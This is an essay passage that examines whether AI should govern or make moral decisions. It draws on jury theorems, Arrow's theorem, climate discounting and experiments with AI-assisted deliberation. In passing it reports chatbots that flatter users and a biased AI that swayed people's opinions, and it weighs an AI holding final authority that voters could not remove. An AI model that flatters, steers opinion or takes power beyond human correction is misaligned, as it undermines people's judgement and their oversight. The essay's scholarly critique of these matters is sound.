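Bentham's Bulldog thinks the case for handing over to AI holds whether or not moral facts exist. On this view, people should build AIs that are very good at philosophy and direct them to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is. If nothing is, the AIs should pursue a reasonable compromise among human values. Either way, the result is likely to be far better than what people would produce by muddling through. Bentham's Bulldog approves of similar wording in Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which adds a middle case where there is no universal ethics but humanity's moral traditions would reach a consensus as they developed.

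Even if moral facts exist, an AI may not be able to find them. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answers in ethics are harder to verify than in many other fields, but thinks AIs have decent odds of eventually solving every difficult ethical question. To check whether an AI was good enough, people could design benchmarks and ask professional philosophers whether it was better at philosophy than the best humans. People could then ask the AI whether moral facts exist.

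Philosophers disagree about the answers. They could still agree that an AI argued rigorously and noticed objections they had missed, which would be real evidence of skill. But brilliant human philosophers have argued their way to opposite conclusions, so skill in argument doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If questions about ends have correct answers, people would have some reason to think the AI more likely than they are to find them, though much less reason than they would have for a forecast they could check.

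One of the moral facts might be that people should govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that an AI better at moral reasoning would probably know this and leave people free to decide. That is reassuring if the AI is right, but it means the AI could discover moral facts that count against having put it in charge.

Bentham's Bulldog imagines that, if there are no moral facts, the AI would act like a parliament of the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. In the example, 50% are totalists, who judge a population by its total welfare. Another 30% hold a person-affecting view, on which there is typically no moral reason to create extra happy people. The remaining 20% think an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above a certain level. These theories can conflict so sharply that, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, a totalist's ideal world could be actively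 bad according to someone who requires a minimum level.

Such a parliament could compromise in several reasonable ways, which can give different results. Suppose its three blocs want pension ages of 65, 67 and 70, in the same proportions. In a vote between 65 and 67, the supporters of 70 would back 67, and the vote would tie at 50% each. A weighted average would give 66.6. A lottery in proportion to support would choose 65 half the time. Without moral facts, no method is the correct one, so someone has to choose the method and decide which values are reasonable enough to include.

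The best reply from Bentham's Bulldog is that almost any deliberate compromise would be better than a future in which most people never aim at what is best. That may be true for the use of space resources, the essay's main concern. It is less convincing for pensions, where legislatures already bargain among competing values. The imagined parliament differs from the real one mainly in representing what people would think after ideal reflection, and citizens could fairly ask why those hypothetical views should override their actual ones.

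If there are no moral facts, it also can't be a moral fact that people ought to cede rule. A defender can use Estlund's undemanding sense of truth, in which anyone who sincerely thinks people ought to cede rule can also call that claim true. But then someone who values self-government more has different commitments, and hasn't overlooked any fact that the AI could point out.

### Questions with no single best answer

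Moral facts might settle some questions and leave others open, although the dilemma is easiest to follow if they settle all or none. Slavery could be wrong whatever anyone thinks, even if there is no fact about whether people should retire at 66 or 67. Bentham's Bulldog allows for something like this in a footnote, where he says some person-affecting views probably imply that a world with many extra happy people is incomparable with other worlds, so that neither is better.

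Philosophers test whether two options are tied or incomparable by slightly improving one of them. Suppose one plan pays a modest pension from age 66 and another pays a larger one from 68, and a well-informed voter can't say that either is better. If the plans were tied, an extra euro a month under the first should make it better. Many people would still be undecided, which suggests that the plans were never equal. A sceptic might say that one plan was slightly better all along and people couldn't tell. Perhaps an AI could, but it is hard to see how anyone would check its answer.

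When options are tied or incomparable, an AI can still help by ruling out bad plans, such as one that costs more and leaves everyone worse off. But when no remaining plan is better than the others, even a perfect judge can't choose better than an ordinary voter. Letting the AI pick one wouldn't be a mistake, but its performance would create no duty to let it, and the people who have to live with the plan might reasonably want to choose it themselves.

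Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has no single correct answer. Some democracies have legalised assisted dying while others have refused, and perhaps neither choice is better. But one side may be wrong, as the defenders of slavery were. Supporters of AI rule can take long-running disagreement as evidence that people are bad at finding moral truths and need help.

### What each position implies for AI rule

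If Cohen, Landemore and Estlund are right that a policy can be correct regardless of how it was chosen, an AI could in principle make better decisions than people about ends as well as facts and means. The argument from better performance works only if a large share of government decisions have correct answers, including the questions about ends that divide voters. Decisions about primary bads make up only a small part of that share.

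If Riker is right, an AI that met a circle of majorities couldn't justify its choice as what the people want, however well it knew their preferences, and would need some other standard. On a purely procedural view, voters' choice of a pension age is acceptable because they made it fairly, so an AI that chose the same age for them would lack that justification. On Arendt's view, the AI could establish the size of the shortfall but not end the argument about who should bear it. All three positions allow people to ask an AI for forecasts and for ways to reach aims they have settled, so none of them undermines a duty to consult it.

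At least where ends are in dispute, the claim that an AI governs better therefore requires a correct answer, but having one isn't enough to show that the AI should govern. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out a standard argument for rule by experts: political questions have true answers, only a few people know them, those who know should rule, and so those few should rule. Estlund grants the first two premises, at least for the sake of argument. He rejects the third because being right doesn't give anyone the authority to rule, and he calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy.

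## Compare an AI with citizens at finding the answer

Suppose the pension question has a correct answer, so that one of two plans is better. The argument from better performance then works only if an AI finds the better plan more often than the electorate as a whole does. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to be correct than any humans, "individually or collectively". A group can be much more accurate than any of its members, so outperforming each citizen individually is not enough.

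### How mediocre voters can make a good crowd

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic reason in 1785, in what philosophers now call the jury theorem. Take an odd number of voters, n, who choose between two options, one of them correct. Assume that each voter has the same probability p of being right, and that the voters are independent, meaning that one voter's being right tells you nothing about whether another is. The majority is then right with probability

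P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those k voters are a majority. As the group grows, P rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

Here is how such voters would do against an AI that is right 95% of the time.

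| Voters | Each is right | The majority is right | More reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 independent | 55% | 99.9% | Voters |
| 1,001 independent | 51% | 74% | AI |
| 1,001 independent | 49% | 26% | AI |
| 1,001 who share sources, equivalent to 11 independent | 55% | 63% | AI |

An AI can therefore be far more accurate than every individual voter and still be less accurate than their majority vote. A majority of 1,001 independent voters matches the AI if each voter is right about 52.6% of the time. If each is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800 voters to match the AI, and the majority in an electorate of millions would almost never be wrong. Hardly anyone believes that of a real electorate, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

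The most doubtful assumption is that voters judge independently. Suppose the 1,001 voters read eleven newspapers, with 91 readers each, and everyone adopts their paper's view. If each paper is right 55% of the time, the majority is right only when at least six papers are, which gives the 63% in the table. A secret ballot wouldn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and background assumptions.

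Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version that allows for this, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. A huge crowd is about as reliable as its evidence. If the shared evidence misleads people one time in five, the majority will be wrong about one time in five, however many people vote. But an AI that learned from the same public record would often be misled on the same occasions, so bad evidence isn't in itself a reason to prefer the AI.

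An AI's judgement can also be combined with the citizens' judgements. The best way to pool independent judgements is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. An AI that is right 95% of the time then gets as much weight as about 15 voters who are each right 55% of the time, or about 74 who are each right 51% of the time. It should be able to decide a close vote but not overturn a clear majority, which is a good argument for consulting it.

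### The case that voters are wrong together

Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, but less likely if each has a 49% chance. Critics of democracy think that on many questions voters are right less than half the time. Brennan made this case in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). A single vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, or even to form their beliefs carefully. He compares some electorates to a jury that ignores the trial, or convicts because of a conspiracy theory.

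Optimists reply that ignorant voters' errors cancel out. If 100 of our 1,001 voters know the right answer and the other 901 toss coins, the coin-tossers split roughly evenly, and the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation. The result depends heavily on the ignorant voters not leaning toward the wrong answer. If each of the 901 has a 44% chance of being right instead of 50%, the majority is right only about 39% of the time.

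The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors lean in consistent directions. He compared economists' answers to survey questions with the public's and found, for instance, that the public overrated the harm from foreign trade. Economists tend to be well paid and secure in their jobs, which could bias their answers, but much of the gap remained after Caplan adjusted for income, job security and political views. This is decent evidence that voters make systematic mistakes about economic facts and means. It is much weaker evidence about ends, where economists have no special standing.

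Voters can also rely on other people's competence. Brennan grants that someone who knows nothing about the candidates, but follows a clever and reasonable sister's endorsement, may be a competent voter. Many people probably vote this way. But two sisters who always vote alike amount to only one independent vote.

### Whether diversity can beat ability

The jury theorem is only about counting votes. Some defenders of democracy instead think crowds do well because different people get stuck at different points in a problem. Hong and Page (2004) offered a simulation and a theorem in support of this idea in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, and Landemore drew on the theorem in her defence of democracy.

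The simulation puts 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver has three step lengths, say 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points that far ahead, moves if it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps helps. The next solver takes over from there, and the group stops when all its members are stuck. With steps of up to 20 points, a group of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 93.5, while a group of ten solvers picked at random reached 96.1. The best solvers resembled one another, so they tended to get stuck at the same points.

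The theorem assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that wherever one gets stuck another can improve the solution, and that one solver is the best on average. Under these assumptions, for some group sizes, a random group of solvers will outperform a group of the best solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. If you draw fifty times at random from six solvers, you will almost certainly get all six, who together always find the answer. If you draw 10,000 times and keep the best fifty, you will get fifty copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. The first group predictably wins, but this result doesn't apply to hiring people, because they don't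 come in copies.

Thompson also reran the simulation, and the random group did win. But groups built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random group, so diversity as Hong and Page measured it can't be the whole explanation. A solver that checked all 2,000 points would beat any group that didn't always find the highest one. A fast AI might be such a solver for problems where it can list and score all the options.

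*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) extends the criticism to Landemore. The theorem requires all solvers to agree on the value of every outcome, but voters arguing about pensions don't. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, ability beats diversity, which would favour a form of epistocracy. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes, more mildly, that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models don't reliably show whether or when it does.

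So the theorem gives democrats little help. But the assumption that makes it absurd for people is realistic for AI, because a developer can run a million copies of one model. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found that groups of different AI models became more accurate by deliberating, while groups of clones did not. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents lost much of their diversity of opinion even when working alone, and more when they interacted, so that their final agreement "may be one voice repeated". A ministry staffed by copies of one AI would be closer to a single very able official than to a parliament.

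### Knowledge that only those affected hold

A better argument for citizens is that they know things nobody else does. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which boat is about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily and never reach the planner's statistics, but prices let people act on them even though no one has collected them.

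Most government decisions have no market price to gather what people know, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) that democratic institutions can gather it. She discusses village forestry groups in South Asia that made worse rules because they largely excluded women, who gathered much of the firewood and knew how the forest was being used. Anderson follows John Dewey in treating democracy as a kind of experiment, in which people who live under a policy report its failures through votes, protests and the press, and the government tries again. This model fits real politics better than one based on a single vote on a question with two answers.

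Defenders of AI rule can reply that the AI could ask people, and might not even need to ask if it could predict their answers.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of prediction so far. The researchers gave sixteen language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a description of a population and a survey question, and had each estimate the share of people choosing each answer. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people you would have to interview to be equally accurate on average. That number ranged from 6 to 23 on 961 questions from older surveys, and from 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training.

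When the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, a poll of 23 people will typically be off by about ten percentage points, enough to make a clear majority look like a tie. On the older surveys, all sixteen models combined were only as accurate as a poll of 25 people, because the models mostly make the same mistakes. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time.

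The models also did worst on some of the people a government most needs to hear from. Even the best model was only as useful as 13 to 17 real respondents on surveys of populations that are less present online, such as those in Africa and Latin America. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns against replacing real surveys with simulated ones, particularly for groups scarce in the training data.

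The models predict much better when given real answers. On one set of weekly American polls, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents, which rose to about 50 when it was given the results for half of the survey's other questions. When it predicted the views of a subgroup, such as younger voters, giving it the result for the whole population raised the equivalent sample from 27 to 163. An AI can therefore get much more out of a survey, but someone still has to survey real people.

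If the AI did ask, it could interview every roofer in the country at length, which no ministry has ever managed, and this would weaken Hayek's argument considerably. But an interviewer has to know what to ask about, and people often discover what is wrong with a policy only after living under it. People may also answer strategically if their answers decide who gets a pension. Elections have these problems too, but voters can raise a subject that the government never thought of or would rather avoid. An AI that interviewed people this thoroughly would have a strong claim to advise on nearly everything, though its advantage over the voters would still depend partly on how much they told it.

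### Whether chatbots are making people think alike

The comparison may also be changing as more people consult AI before making up their minds. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes how the number of independent minds in a crowd could shrink to the number of distinct models its members use, perhaps three to five. As in the newspaper example, many people would share a source, but there would be fewer sources.

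Following a good AI would also make each person more accurate, but it could make the majority either more or less accurate. Suppose all 1,001 voters adopt the view of an AI that is right 95% of the time. If they were previously independent and each right 55% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 95%. If each was instead right 51% of the time, it rises from 74% to 95%. In both cases, voting can no longer correct the AI's mistakes.

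Chatbots can weaken the crowd like this only if they lean the same way and people follow them. The evidence that they lean the same way is fairly good. Bang and colleagues found shared errors, and Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, collected 70 million claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. The claims have become substantially more varied over three years, but every model's claims were still less varied than the top 40 pages of a web search.

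Whether people follow is less clear. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes an experiment in *Science Advances* in which some 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI and largely converged on its position. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested an ordinary chatbot with 1,500 people on 30 decision tasks. The chatbot tended to flatter people and take their side, but talking to it still narrowed the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. At least some of this convergence came from people learning, which is a good reason to agree more.

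By contrast, the most directly political test, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), found no narrowing of opinion. It had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six chatbots, or chat about travel instead. Among those who discussed policy, the spread of opinion on the proposals rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which wasn't significantly different from the change in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same.

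Voters who phrase their opinions alike can still disagree, so it matters whether AI is making people's ideas more similar or only their writing styles. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which AI use made people's ideas slightly more similar. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that writing styles had converged without any change in overall meaning.

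None of these experiments measured whether voters' mistakes have become more correlated, which is what matters most for the jury theorem. Opinions can stay just as spread out while everyone shifts a little in the same direction. Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations moved average views and that the six chatbots had strikingly similar effects. The shifts tended to match those in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens heard from experts and debated one another, so the shared shift may have been an improvement. A large loss of independence among voters is a reasonable worry, but not yet an established fact.

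### Telling who is right about ends

The argument so far assumes that someone can measure how often the voters and the AI are right. For a forecast of the pension fund's balance, people can wait and compare it with the actual balance. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of an eclipse in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Someone who knows no astronomy can't follow the calculation but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Similarly, a biopsy can show whether an AI was right about a shadow on a scan.

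Sarah McGrath, another philosopher, argues that moral judgement lacks any such independent check. If an AI concludes that a roofer's lost year of retirement matters more than a lower payroll tax for a 25-year-old, no later event will show whether it was right. We can compare its conclusion only with other moral judgements, and people disagree about those.

Goldman lists other ways for a layperson to choose between experts, but most of them work badly here. The layperson could judge who argues better, but a very capable AI might win the argument whichever side it took. They could ask whether other experts agree, but agreement among AI models is weak evidence if the models share their errors. They could look at credentials, but would then have to decide whether to trust whoever awards them. Checking for conflicts of interest is more useful, and the AI's developer would usually have some.

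People can still rule out bad moral judges. An AI that defended slavery, contradicted itself from one day to the next or overlooked everyone who does manual work would fail by almost anyone's standards. But people can't easily use such tests to tell which of two thoughtful judges is right about the roofer. Estlund thinks that handing some issues to the right experts would improve decisions, and that the hard part is "knowing, and publicly justifying, which experts to rely on", in words Brennan quotes.

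The case for voters has the same gap. Nobody has shown whether citizens are right 55% or 45% of the time about what younger workers owe older ones, so a democrat can't apply the table's 99.9% to that part of the decision.

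## Settle whose goals the AI would pursue

Neither an AI nor the voters can yet show that their goals are the right ones. This matters because even an AI that knew the consequences of every policy wouldn't know from that alone which one to choose. An example from climate economics shows why.

### One perfect forecast, two decisions

Suppose an AI whose climate forecasts are always right predicts that certain emissions will do €1,000,000 of damage in exactly 100 years. Preventing the damage would cost €100,000 today. To decide whether to pay, economists use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later costs and benefits count for less. At a rate r, the damage is worth 1,000,000 ÷ (1 + r)¹⁰⁰ today. At 1.4% that is about €249,000, so the government should pay. At 5.5% it is about €4,700, so paying would waste most of the money.

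The two rates come from a dispute between economists. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government in 2006 called for urgent cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that the urgency came from an extreme assumption about discounting. The dispute is easiest to follow through the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and δ is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they live later. The term η measures aversion to inequality. The higher η is, the less an extra euro counts when it goes to someone richer, as people in the future probably will be.

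| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of €1,000,000 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | €249,000 |
| Nordhaus, with δ at 1% | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | €7,600 |
| Nordhaus, with δ at 1.5% | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | €4,700 |

The Fifth Assessment Report (2014) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, confirms 1.4% for Stern but lists 5% for Nordhaus. The 5.5% often linked with Nordhaus follows if δ is 1.5%, a value other economists attribute to him.

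A better forecast could settle g but not δ or η. The IPCC explains η with a country where half the people consume twice as much as the other half. Someone who would take up to two units from each rich person to give each poor person one more unit has an η of 1, and someone who would take up to four has an η of 2.

Experts disagree less than the dispute suggests, but enough to change the decision. The IPCC found a relative consensus that δ should be zero and η between 1 and 3. Even if the AI correctly predicted growth of exactly 2%, those values would allow any discount rate from 2% to 6%. The damage would be worth about €138,000 today at 2% and about €3,000 at 6%, so spending the €100,000 would be worthwhile only at the lower rate.

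Nordhaus prefers a discount rate that matches what savers and investors earn in the market, which an AI could estimate from data. But people who aren't born yet can't trade in today's markets, so market rates leave out the people the damage would hurt. The IPCC calls the choice of rate "mostly a normative problem", meaning it is about what ought to be done. Following the market is a defensible answer, but somebody has to choose it.

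An AI could still help people choose by showing them what each rate implies. Nordhaus calculates that, on Stern's assumptions, it would be worth giving up 15% of the world's consumption today to avoid a loss of 0.01% of output each year from 2200 onwards. He finds this absurd. A defender of Stern can answer that a δ of 1.5% counts the welfare of someone living a century from now at less than a quarter of ours, merely because of when they live. Both points might reasonably change people's minds, but people who accept both calculations can still disagree about which implication is worse.

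### Why "do what people want" is an incomplete instruction

Perhaps the AI should take its goals from the public, but that instruction doesn't specify how to combine people's conflicting preferences. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 shows that, when there are three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions. Someone would therefore have to decide which condition to give up.

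Take a finite group of at least two voters and at least three options. Each voter ranks the options, with ties allowed. A rule turns the voters' rankings into one ranking for the group, which has to be consistent: if the group ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it must rank A at least as high as C. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four of these conditions, which *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) calls fairness conditions:

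- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a group ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- Unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

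Majority voting shows how the difficulty arises. If each of the three groups in the pension example has one vote, different majorities prefer raising the age to raising contributions, raising contributions to cutting pensions, and cutting pensions to raising the age, so the votes give no consistent ranking.

A points system avoids circles but breaks the independence condition. In a Borda count with three options, a first place earns two points and a second place one. Suppose a city can afford only one of a flood wall, a school or a tax cut. Three voters rank the wall first, then the school, then the tax cut, while two others rank the school first, then the tax cut, then the wall. The school wins by 7 points to the wall's 6. If the city drops the tax cut, which nobody put first, the wall beats the school by three votes to two, although no voter has changed their mind about either.

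A more intelligent AI would still face this problem, because the theorem already assumes that whoever applies the rule knows every voter's ranking perfectly. An AI told to do what people want would need a rule for combining their wishes, and different rules can give different results.

The public can still have some clear preferences under Arrow's theorem. If every voter prefers the wall to the tax cut, so does the group. The theorem also applies to human parliaments as much as to an AI, so it gives no reason to prefer either. One way around it, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) considers, is to let chance play a part, since the theorem covers only rules that leave nothing to chance. Another is for the AI to count how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out. But it would then have to decide how to compare one person's strong wish with another's, and people would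 have a reason to exaggerate.

AI developers already use such rules, often without spelling them out. To train a chatbot, they typically ask people which of two answers is better, then fit a score that predicts the choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under ideal conditions this method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. A Borda count tends to favour answers that few people strongly object to over answers that a narrow majority prefers. Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a simple majority. This changes the voting rule, usually without the voters being asked.

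### Experiments in letting people set the goal

Researchers have tried giving the public a more deliberate role. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI design a way of sharing out money that people would vote for. In each round of their game, four players chose how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a sharing scheme paid it back to them. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three received the same number or fewer. The researchers trained the AI to win as many votes as possible from simulated players that imitated real ones. New players then tried its scheme and a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

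| Rival scheme | Votes for the AI's scheme |
|---|---|
| Equal payments to everyone | 66.2% |
| Payments in proportion to the coins put in | 60.8% |
| Payments by the share of one's own coins put in | 54.5% |
| Payments chosen by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The AI's scheme mostly rewarded players for how much they gave relative to what they had, and paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It wasn't the favourite under the most unequal starting conditions, where it got 47.4% against the scheme in the third row, though the difference was not reliable.

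This is good evidence that an AI can find a policy that people will vote for. But the researchers chose winning votes as the goal, and they decided that the three poorer players could outvote the richer one. The players also had money at stake, so their votes may reflect which scheme paid them better as much as which they thought fair.

The Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, works with people's opinions instead of payments. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing it with 5,734 people in Britain. The members of a small group each write down their view on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts group statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks a winner in a simulated election. The members then rank the drafts they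 are shown and criticise the winner, which the system then revises.

In 75 of the groups, one member wrote statements to compete with the machine's and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Deliberating with the machine also raised agreement by about eight points, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100 (unanimity). Agreement didn't rise in groups that only read one another's opinions. The AI may not be the only cause, since views converged by a similar amount when the human's statement won.

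The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions, but not on the retirement age. The assembly skipped the usual stage in which members hear from experts.

The 56% figure shows that an AI can draft a statement that members of a small group prefer to one by a trained amateur. It doesn't show that the statement is correct, because the machine is designed to produce statements people approve of, and two groups could approve opposite statements. It also doesn't show that the members would let an AI decide the matter, since they were only choosing between drafts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that critics of the machine commonly argue that people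 must also be able to trace and contest how it represents them.

Somebody also has to choose how the machine counts its simulated votes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes an earlier system whose developers tried several ways of combining preferences, from weighing every member equally to considering only the member who disagreed most. Different methods could favour different statements from the same set of opinions. The essay presents this choice as a useful way to make the process fairer. It may be, but whoever makes the choice has some power over the result.

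A newer system needs even less input from people. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate for them, often without the user present. Across 140 deliberations with 159 agents, opinions the agents wrote on their own resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649, where identical texts score 1). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is tentative because it includes only 33 interview-based opinions, but it suggests that the agents' opinions came partly from the language model instead of the user. A longer user profile didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

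It isn't clear that the public wants this kind of help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran parts of it, though they hadn't seen what the AI could produce. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) think there is no single collective will for such tools to discover. They recommend treating AI summaries of opinion as guides and warn against making them binding. That seems right, because these experiments support using AI to help people work out what they want but offer little evidence on whether it should make the final decision.

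### Dividing decisions among moral theories

Another way to set the goal is to give each moral theory a share of the power. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament for a person who is unsure which theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a parliament of ideally reflective views, which extends this idea from one person to a whole society.

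This approach is attractive because no theory's supporters get everything, and each group can trade what it cares about less for what it cares about more. For instance, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs use distant resources for whatever matters most morally. People who care mainly about life on Earth would give up little they want. But such bargains are harder when everyone wants the same thing, as when older and younger workers argue over a pension fund.

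In the damage forecast, the decision can depend on how the parliament averages its members' views. Suppose half the seats go to Stern's rate of 1.4% and half to 5.5%. If the parliament averages the rates, it gets 3.45%, values the damage at about €34,000 today, and won't pay €100,000 to prevent it. If it averages the two present values instead, it gets about €127,000 and will pay. Under the second method, it pays only if Stern's side holds more than about 39% of the seats.

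If the developer sets the weights, a company is deciding how much future people count. Surveying moral philosophers would give the job to experts, but someone would have to choose which philosophers to ask. Surveying the public would be more democratic, but it would measure what people think now, while the proposal calls for what they would think after ideal reflection. Nobody can observe that, so the AI would have to predict it, and would then be deciding much of its own mandate. Whoever sets the weights must also decide what counts as a separate theory, because a view might gain influence without gaining supporters if three slightly different versions of it each got seats.

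Despite these problems, a moral parliament could be a good way to avoid relying entirely on one theory, if the person using it already has the right to decide. But it can't establish who has that right, because someone has to choose the delegates before they can vote.

### Governments already impose contested values

A defender of AI rule can reply that human governments do the same. The British Treasury's guidance sets a discount rate of 3.5%, falling for effects further in the future, and the rate in a French official report is 4%. Probably few voters in either country have heard of these numbers. Every tax law also imposes some people's idea of fairness on others who voted against it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that countries already exclude children from voting, and that values will drift over the centuries anyway, so keeping humans in charge wouldn't preserve the values we have now.

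The reply is largely right, since all government would be wrong if imposing contested values always were. But it only removes an objection to AI rule and doesn't give a reason for it. A minister can tell the Treasury to change its discount rate, and voters can remove the minister. An AI that used a rate set by the legislature would be in much the same position as the Treasury, and people could defer to its calculations without letting it govern. An AI with the final say would choose the rate itself, and voters who thought it gave too little weight to their grandchildren could not remove it.

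Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call the problem a "justificatory gap". If people knew which ends were right, they could justify imposing them on that basis. But reasonable people disagree about which ends are right, and they aren't sure there is a right answer. Letting everyone affected have a say is meant to fill the gap with a political justification.

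Steingrüber and Baum don't think this settles the matter in favour of democracy. Defenders of democracy would have to show, among other things, that an AI's values can coerce the people who use it and that a vote would make the coercion legitimate. Doubting the coercion is reasonable for a chatbot, which people can stop using, but much less so for an AI that sets taxes. Whether a vote is enough to make it legitimate is a harder question, and Steingrüber and Baum suggest that combining experts with public participation may work better than either alone.

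The weakness of voting is especially clear with climate damage, because most of the people it will hurt a century from now can't vote today. An AI might represent them more faithfully than any living electorate would, which is one of the better arguments for giving it some part in the decision. But how much their welfare should count against ours is the question about δ again, and a record of excellent forecasts doesn't entitle anyone to answer it for everybody else. An AI that understood the climate perfectly would serve Stern's aims or Nordhaus's equally well, and better than any ministry could. Both sides would therefore have good reason to use it, but its skill wouldn't be a reason for either to let it choose between their aims.

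## Ask whether results could show that an AI governs better

Suppose a country has settled its aims for pensions, including how to weigh a roofer's lost year of retirement against a younger worker's payroll tax. An AI recommends a pension age of 67, and the minister prefers 68. One of the two may be the better judge of how to achieve those aims. People can assess driverless cars by counting crashes, but it is much less clear what they would count to compare the AI with the minister.

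### Why a government's record is hard to read

A worker who is 50 when the law passes won't retire for nearly two decades, so most of the results will arrive long after the minister has left office. By then the fund's finances will also depend on immigration, wages, the stock market and perhaps an epidemic. If the country chooses 68, nobody can see what would have happened at 67. Other countries' reforms offer a little evidence, but none of those countries had the same population, debts and labour market in the same year.

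The missing alternative is the worst of these problems, because showing that one option is better requires comparing it with the other. A government could have the AI file sealed recommendations for years while ministers went on deciding. This would be a cheap, sensible experiment and a fair test of the AI's forecasts. But it wouldn't show whether the AI or the ministers made better decisions, because only the ministers' option gets tried when they disagree, and there is no difference to compare when they agree.

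### When experience makes people good judges

Ministers might answer that they have learned to govern by governing. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give a way to test such claims. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career exposing flawed intuitions, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuitions work, and they expected to disagree. Instead they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

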